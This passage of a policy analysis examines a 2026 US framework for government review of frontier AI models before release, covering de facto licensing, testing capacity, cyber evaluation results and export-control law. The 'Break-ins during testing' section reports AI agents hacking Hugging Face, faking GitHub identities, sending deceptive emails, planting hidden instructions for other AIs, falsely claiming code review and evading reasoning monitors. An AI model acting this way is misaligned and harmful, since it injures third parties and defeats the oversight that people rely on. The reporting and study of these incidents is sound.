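By those accounts, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". This definition is vaguer than the order's, and possibly broader, because the order tied coverage to a measured level of cyber capability. The classified benchmark may supply the missing precision, but one source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

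During the review period, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Axios also reported in August that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more informative, since a model can change a lot late in development, but any delay then comes when the company is ready to sell it.

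The framework excludes open models and states that it should not be read as restricting them after release. So the government has no agreed process for examining an open-weight model with Mythos-like abilities before its release, although open-weight releases are the only kind nobody can reverse. However, a 30-day review of American open models would not delay a Chinese one. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings, and that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. These contacts do not establish that Nvidia influenced the exclusion.

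The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report harm that an advanced model causes before its release. That gap became obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation in July. When Axios asked about the framework, a White House official said only that work with industry to implement it was continuing.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text on 7 August and sued at the start of September. Allen (2026) presents the group's side of the case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government said it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses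 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September.

The index of withheld records confirms that a finished document exists, a seven-page text titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. The government is withholding it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged communications inside the government. The privilege exemption may be difficult to defend because officials showed the framework to private companies.

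Another withheld record is a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. According to the index, it includes a discussion of legal authorities between the National Cyber Director's office and government lawyers. So officials were discussing their legal powers before Trump signed the order, but outsiders can't tell what they concluded.

### Is it de facto licensing?

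A system of de facto licensing is one in which no law requires permission to release a model but developers do not release without it. Adam Conner argues that the United States now has one in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created it, and builds the case from several together:

1. The administration sets the standards for the strongest models, influences who gets them early, and influences when the public can have them.
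2. When Anthropic did not do what officials asked in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took its models off the market.
3. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials had approved.
4. Every other developer saw what happened to Anthropic and can expect similar treatment.
5. Therefore developers of the strongest models need the government's permission in practice, whatever the order calls the process.

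This criticism extends beyond the president's opponents. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was "concocting" a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The law firm Ropes & Gray was more cautious, writing in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (June 2026) that the arrangements could become expectations that companies feel they must meet.

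When GPT-5.6 was about to launch, the White House said that it neither requires nor grants permission. The order supports this legally, since Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But Conner is describing how companies behave, and a company can wait for approval it does not legally need.

Conner goes too far when he calls the June export controls a "stark contradiction" of that clause. The clause prevents officials from finding a licensing power in section 3, but it does not limit their powers under other laws, and section 5(a) preserves the authority agencies already have. The Commerce Department acted under export control law, so the clause can be accurate without protecting a developer from a letter like the one Anthropic received.

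A better objection is that developers have other reasons to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the Commerce Department's testers examine their models before and after release since 2024, under agreements the government announced. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Within days of the order, OpenAI said it would comply, and Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Tillipman notes that the companies expected to help write the framework's terms. Accepting a voluntary system also helps them argue against a compulsory one. Early access for government testers is therefore poor evidence of coercion. Conner's case depends much more on the delay to GPT-5.6 and the approval of individual customers, both of which OpenAI plainly did not want.

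Tillipman thinks most of the pressure comes from federal contracts. All the major developers already supply the government and want to sell it more. Earlier in 2026, after a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the government designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but the other developers had seen how the government could respond to defiance. In early June, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security also directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies.

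In June, before the framework existed, Tillipman forecast by analogy with earlier schemes that agencies could make a review like this a condition of doing business without any new law. At first, a company that had taken part might score better when it bid for a contract. Later, an agency could refuse bids from companies that had not taken part. FedRAMP, the government's security approval scheme for cloud services, similarly began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and eventually became law. The pressure can also reach a developer with no federal contract, because a company that builds the developer's model into a product for an agency may have to pass on the agency's terms.

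If she is right, participation is not a free choice for most large developers, which supports Conner's conclusion. But losing federal business is different from being refused a licence, because the developer could still sell to everyone else. Of the measures in 2026, only the letter of 12 June took a model away from the public against its developer's wishes, and Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. His main worry is that nothing stops a president from abusing the same power. For example, he suggests, the White House could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee.

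"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June and July. There is weaker evidence that licensing is now a permanent system. The framework reportedly leaves out open models and is likely to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, so any licensing would cover only a few developers. The licensing claim would look wrong if one of those developers released a covered model without the review and suffered no consequences. No such case is publicly known, but outsiders would have trouble recognising one because they don't know which models are covered or what their developers agreed to. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the covered models among the unknowns, along with whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

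### Can the government do the reviewing?

Before the order, CAISI was mainly responsible for model testing. It is the Commerce Department centre that later examined Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, and the department had named it the industry's main point of contact for AI testing. The order gave the NSA, rather than CAISI, the power to decide which models are covered. CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only has to be consulted.

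The NSA is the obvious agency to judge cyber threats, and much of the relevant evidence is classified. But Tillipman argues that the NSA is poorly placed to run a standard that may decide who can sell to the government. She proposes that CAISI publish the standard and the NSA add a confidential annex. The order doesn't specify how many people or how much money the NSA should devote to the work, so its capacity is hard to judge from outside, while CAISI's problems are more visible.

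The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an executive order of 29 September that required the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the new name fits that order. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in.

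Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials told the centre to halt public reports on its assessments while they put the order into effect. The pause had not ended by 8 November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In the June dispute, the lack of a published assessment means that nobody outside the government can check whether the risk evaluation Jeffrey Kessler cited to Congress supported the letter to Anthropic.

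Control of the centre has shifted towards the White House. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials instead told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to one of its offices informally.

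Critics of the move fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but interference in unpublished reports would be hard to detect.

Despite these weaknesses, CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during its short preview, with OpenAI's help. A small team can probably manage that when only one or two companies have a launch pending and want to cooperate. Several covered models arriving in the same month, or a developer that disputed the results, would be harder to handle. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

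MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, said on 12 October that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify the results.

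Six companies have since agreed in a separate voluntary accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will choose the auditors, so the government would still need its own experts to check the audits.

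## What is the security case for government control?

The security case for government control starts from the harm a frontier model can do to people who neither built nor bought it. If a customer uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer the harm, while the developer keeps the subscription fee. Developers and customers therefore have less reason to prevent such attacks than the public does.

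Before the executive order of 2 June, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) recounts. In one respect the case for vetting models is stronger than the case for vetting medicines. A harmful drug mostly injures the patient who takes it, whereas a model that is good at hacking mostly endangers strangers, who can't protect themselves by declining to use it. But the comparison also has a weakness, which Just Security points out. Scientists can test a compound with a known formula, while a model behaves differently depending on further training, on its users and on the systems it connects to. (The article's author works for Mike Posner of New York University, who had made a similar proposal.)

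Harm to third parties doesn't by itself justify restricting access, because a government could instead make developers pay for the damage their models cause. Supporters of gating need to explain why payment afterwards would not be enough, and why the state should have a say in who gets a model first.

### Why involve the government?

The usual security argument for government control is that defenders need time. A model that finds software flaws is equally useful to both sides, but an attacker can use a flaw at once, while a defender has to write a patch, test it and get everyone to install it. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attacker is likely to be quicker. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Matthew Ferren describes the order as an attempt to engineer "a cybersecurity window of opportunity",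 in which defenders find and fix critical flaws before adversaries can exploit them.

In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (May 2026), AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that attackers would have the edge by default and that defenders desperately needed a head start. He would accept a formal system of government approval for the leading developers' largest models, but he expected the White House to improvise a bad one.

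Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing without a government order. Defenders' need for time is therefore a reason to restrict access, but it justifies government control only if developers would widen access too early or give early access to the wrong defenders.

AI developers might choose badly. Vinh Nguyen, the other Council on Foreign Relations commentator, writes that they tend to see existential risk everywhere but lack the national security experience to judge which risks anyone can act on. He says intelligence agencies know more about real adversaries but lack the technical depth to tell new threats from familiar ones. He also thinks the government can't assess capabilities only the developers can see.

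His argument supports an exchange of information more directly than it supports a veto. A company can act on a warning if officials tell it what the threat is. Lutnick's June letter gave Anthropic no such details, so the government's better knowledge did little to help the company. The government needs the power to overrule the developer only when the intelligence is too secret to share or the developer has seen it and disagrees.

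Competition may also make developers release models too early. A company that waits can lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each may want to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a "heated battle" between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. A government could make all developers wait equally, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a power to block releases.

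According to the same report, however, OpenAI had scrapped the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. Anthropic likewise withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. No law required either decision. Companies evidently do sometimes hold back a model despite competition, but the public has no assurance that they will do so next time.

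The Just Security article's strongest argument is that a voluntary system can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Such a system can't restrain a company that is reckless, is controlled by a foreign adversary, or cooperates today and changes its mind later. Companies can give defenders early access and share information voluntarily, but only a government can compel a company that refuses. The article also argues that cybersecurity is the right field for a compulsory threshold because testers can determine relatively objectively whether a model exploits a flaw. It is much harder to determine whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

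A compulsory American system would still not bind a foreign developer that posts its model's weights online. Each test has a clear result, but evaluators have found that a model's overall score depends heavily on how they run the tests.

### What the cyber tests found

Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

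AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In separate tests of single skills, it solved 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could solve any tasks at that level before April 2025.

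A month later, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation focused on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed to finish Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

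The results also show a problem with a fixed legal threshold. Mythos Preview's success rate doubled between two versions. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. A regulator that allowed fewer tokens or tested an earlier version could have reached a different conclusion about whether the model crossed the threshold.

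AISI also tracks the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. But only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so AISI could no longer measure performance on the longest tasks well.

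OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6 Astra concerns harder targets. On 7 August the company announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. It confirmed that level on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical under OpenAI's rules if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help
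- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which OpenAI had also used to test GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included some of the flaws in that test, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also built a complete attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page.

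OpenAI was judging its own product, though a Critical rating brought it extra costs and delay. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, describes somewhat more modest abilities in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its FrontierCyber suite tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's definition of Critical also refers to hardened targets, so the two organisations may be using "hardened" differently.

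The most recent result, from 1 December, is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which only went on general sale in July, failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

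AISI attached substantial caveats to these results. It had switched off the models' safeguards. No security staff were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent updates. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. But AISI said that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

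Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the test as proof that AI can break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

Attackers have also begun to use AI in real attacks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a large spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. It also cites reports that, by August 2026, suspected Chinese actors had attacked government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a consultancy with a large defence business, so it could gain from its recommendation that the United States speed up its own AI-driven offence and defence.

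### Could attackers do as well without the model?

A restriction prevents only attacks that need the restricted model. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the restriction burdens everyone else and stops very little. To find out whether they can, an evaluator has to estimate the marginal risk, which is the difference between what attackers can do with the model and with the best alternative available to them.

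In spring 2026, anyone could use GPT-5.5, which was about as strong as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was keeping for selected partners. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 a 71.4% success rate on AISI's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also pointed to available alternatives in its argument about the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak.

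Some attackers don't need a frontier model. Ferren points out that ransomware gangs may find it cheaper to buy stolen passwords or ready-made malware, and that China and other capable states can already get into poorly defended infrastructure easily. Restricting access to the newest model changes little for these attackers and targets.

But comparing raw test scores exaggerates how much a public model helps an attacker, because AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, switch off the safeguards of closed models to measure their full ability. A customer who asks the public version to attack a bank faces refusals and monitoring, and may lose the account. An attacker might therefore prefer a weaker open-weight model without these obstacles.

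In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested such an alternative, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. (CAISI published the results even though officials had reportedly ordered a pause on public reports in June.) Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, so gated and safeguarded models were no longer the only ones that could. On average, though, it completed much less of the test than the best American models did. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never reached the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, which the best models reached in 20 tasks on average.

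| Model | Weights | Full attacks on The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | Closed | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 | – |
| Most capable US models in July | Closed | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |

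The difference was wider on real software. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports no verified solutions on FrontierCyber, the suite on which Astra later solved 86 challenges. So at its release, Astra offered attackers who could get past its safeguards much more help than the open-weight models Irregular had tested.

That condition mattered again in November. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* claims that OpenAI first limited its most capable cyber model to vetted security teams, then put comparable models on open sale two weeks later, so banks must assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. OpenAI responded that the public GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that users need separate verification for its cyber functions, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу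 кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which cites The Guardian.

Both accounts can be true, since the model sold to the public may have the same ability behind a filter. The marginal risk then depends on how well the filter works. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but some attempts still worked.

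The strength of the marginal-risk objection therefore depends on the model and the date. It is a strong objection to withholding a model whose equal is already on sale with similar safeguards, but a much weaker one to withholding unrestricted access to Astra. To justify a restriction, a government should be able to name the best alternative that attackers had at the time and show how much worse it was. The Commerce Department published no such comparison when it restricted Fable 5.

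### How long is the head start?

Even a restriction that passes this test will stop working once an open-weight model catches up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap by matching each open model with an earlier closed model that performed similarly. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on tests of single skills, but only Opus 4.5 from November 2025 in the simulated networks. That puts open models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

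Kimi K3's results fit this range. Its average of 17 steps in The Last Ones is close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. At least for cyber work, the results don't fit the claim in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) that open models "have reached frontier performance". But AISI warned that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

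If open-weight developers keep working at their usual pace during a federal review, a full 30-day review uses up roughly 14 to 25 percent of the four-to-seven-month lead before outside defenders can start. The 90-day review in the earlier draft of the order would have used up 42 to 74 percent. Long reviews therefore conflict with the main reason for gating, unless the government shares what it finds with defenders during the review.

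A preview for partners, by contrast, gives that time to defenders. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, or 6 to 11 percent of a lead of this length. The nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5 were 30 to 52 percent. Defenders keep some of their head start after public release, because attackers still have to defeat the safeguards, but they lose it when a comparable open-weight model arrives.

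Gating therefore delays the spread of the capability but does not prevent it. Haigh, who put the lag at 4 to 6 months, expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. Supporters of gating can accept this, since a few months are valuable if defenders use them well, and AISI itself describes the gap as preparation time. A short lead also favours a quick review and a broad list of partners, so that defenders get the model sooner.

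### What did defenders do with the time?

The purpose of a head start is to repair systems, so the best measure of Project Glasswing's success is how many vulnerable machines its partners' work made safe. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a patch and install it on the affected machines.

There is good evidence of progress on the first stage. AISI noted in May that defenders had reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Astra's testers found new flaws in products including a widely used database system and a common browser. Irregular is reporting them to the companies responsible, but someone still has to repair each new flaw.

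Ferren expected the later stages to go badly. He writes that finding flaws is often the easy part for defenders and that consistent patching remains an unsolved problem. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and school districts and water treatment plants often lack the staff for basic security. The federal government, which would have to coordinate a national campaign, has cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially.

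The NCSC's advice in December suggests that much of this work remained undone eight months after Glasswing began. It told British organisations to patch flaws within hours instead of days, to replace internet-facing systems that they couldn't patch or monitor, and to assume until they had done so that someone might already have broken in. This evidence is indirect and comes from Britain, where few organisations had early access, but it fits Ferren's point that the shortage is in repair. Restricting access to a model gives software makers time to write patches, but it doesn't help a water company that has nobody to install them.

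### Break-ins during testing

Government controls on model releases can't prevent harm that a model causes before outsiders get access to it, as happened in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents compromised the company's systems while running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which Hugging Face had no part.

Release controls may have targeted the version of the model with stronger safeguards. After retesting the case, OpenAI said it believed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Testers often remove those safeguards to find out what a model can do at its worst, so a model can have fewer restrictions in the laboratory than it will ever have after release.

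Government testers have the same problem. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, says that in one attempt an agent offered a project some code with hidden instructions for other AI systems, and a second agent then pretended to have reviewed it.

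The agents had not escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that would have blocked cyberattacks. Willison found their behaviour entirely unsurprising in those conditions. A government that reviews dangerous models before release takes on some of the risk it wants to reduce, so its own test sites need strict controls. AISI later changed its security arrangements and ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

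The case for gating against criminals and foreign spies still stands after these incidents, but they add a second problem, which calls for controls on how developers train, test and use models internally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the company's own response, which suggests what such controls might require. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and separated risky work from the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training and testing with tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it writes each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise they should stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds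 about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The federal review covers little of this, because the developer may have been training and using the model for months before the review begins. A longer wait before release could also keep a dangerous model in internal use for longer. To reduce that risk, a government would need rules that apply once a model in training shows serious hacking ability. These rules could require isolated test environments, prompt incident reports and outside inspection.

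It is uncertain how well even strict internal controls would work. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face case, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without its public safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's good behaviour evidently didn't carry over to AISI's own simulations. AISI reported on 28 September that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that others will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

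Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers told it to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

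## Does export control law reach the use of an AI model?

Export control law probably covers a frontier model's weights, and it may cover some of the dangerous things a model can write. It is much less likely to cover a customer typing a question and reading the answer. The Commerce Department assumed that it does in its letter of 12 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of these laws. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, and no court is known to have ruled on whether it had the power to impose them.

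### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute on exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which here means information, such as the know-how for making a chip.

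Under the deemed export rule, a company can export technology without sending anything across a border. The rule treats a release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If an engineer in Seattle shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague, the law can treat this as an export to France. The rule brought Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States under the June letter. Much of the dispute over Fable 5 depends on what counts as a "release".

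An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the letters have usually concerned particular buyers who may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and a public restriction often follows.

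The letter to Anthropic used this familiar tool in a new way. It named no suspect buyer, covered every foreign person, and applied to models that had previously been under no export restriction.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives an export lawyer's defence of acting first. If officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the deemed export and settle the technical argument later. Loveless finds this persuasive, and it is a good reason for the government to have a power it can use quickly. But the defence only works if a deemed export was about to happen, which other lawyers dispute.

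### Two provisions that don't quite fit

Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it. The letter cites two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, which include China, Russia and Venezuela.

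The second provision concerns a list of countries, but the letter restricted all foreign nationals. In the regulations, that term covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere. A Canadian programmer therefore needed a licence under a rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence services. The testers at Britain's AI Security Institute also needed one, and they lost access during an evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

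Mayer Brown accepts that public knowledge of the models' offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using this provision to require licences for every country and every use. Officials could argue that a ban on a few countries would fail because an intelligence service can easily open an account through a third country. That argument mainly supports checking customers' identities, and it does little to explain why Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States needed a licence.

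The first provision isn't tied to a list of countries, so it suits a worldwide control better, but section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires an interagency and public notice process before the government identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether his department had completed that process before it identified the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what authority it had to skip it.

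Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, did not settle this question in his July testimony. According to S&P Global, he contrasted "is informed" letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. The House members had asked about the separate process for emerging technologies. The Commerce Department seems to have combined the speed of "is informed" letters with the breadth of the emerging technologies process, and it is unclear whether the law allows that.

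To use either provision, the department must also have something to control. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three possibilities: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model. The legal case and the people a control would affect are different for each.

### The weights

The weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law. Someone who has them and the model's architecture has a working model. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving a foreign national access to them is probably a release of technology.

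The definition of technology is still a problem. Information counts as technology only if someone needs it to develop, produce or use some other item. (Mayer Brown says the regulations use the word "required" where the statute uses "necessary"; Rozenshtein quotes the regulations as using "necessary" too.) So the department should be able to name the items for which Fable 5 is necessary, but Mayer Brown found none named in the letter. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and wasn't added with AI in mind.

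The AI Diffusion Rule would have avoided this difficulty by giving weights their own entry on the control list, but the Trump administration had stopped enforcing it in 2025, so it was a poor basis for a letter in 2026. BIS could instead have used 0Y521, a temporary category for new items. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical characteristics that concern it, it could publish them under this category so that all developers would know the threshold.

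A control on weights would also have done little about the jailbreak. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so the control would have left Fable 5 on sale everywhere. It would mainly have affected Anthropic staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and eventually make it very hard for American developers to recruit abroad.

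### Dangerous outputs

Rozenshtein's second possibility is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and they treat the information needed to develop or use those items as technology. If a model gives a foreign user that information, the answer arguably qualifies.

This theory fits the word "release", because the user receives the answer. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that point but doubts that the theory can justify the June letter. The letter imposed its licence requirement on the two models by name, without mentioning individual outputs or saying which controlled items they might help someone build. When the letter went out, the answers that worried officials did not exist yet. At most, foreign users had potential access to them, which BIS has said is not a release.

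A control on outputs would affect far fewer people than the letter did. A user in Paris who asks Fable 5 to edit a novel receives nothing that the regulations cover. To justify banning all foreign use because of a few dangerous answers, the department has to argue that Anthropic's filters can't separate those answers from harmless ones, so only a complete ban is safe. The legal question then depends on the facts of the jailbreak, which the two sides never agreed on. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak produced only what other public models would produce, a complete ban on its models is hard to defend on this ground.

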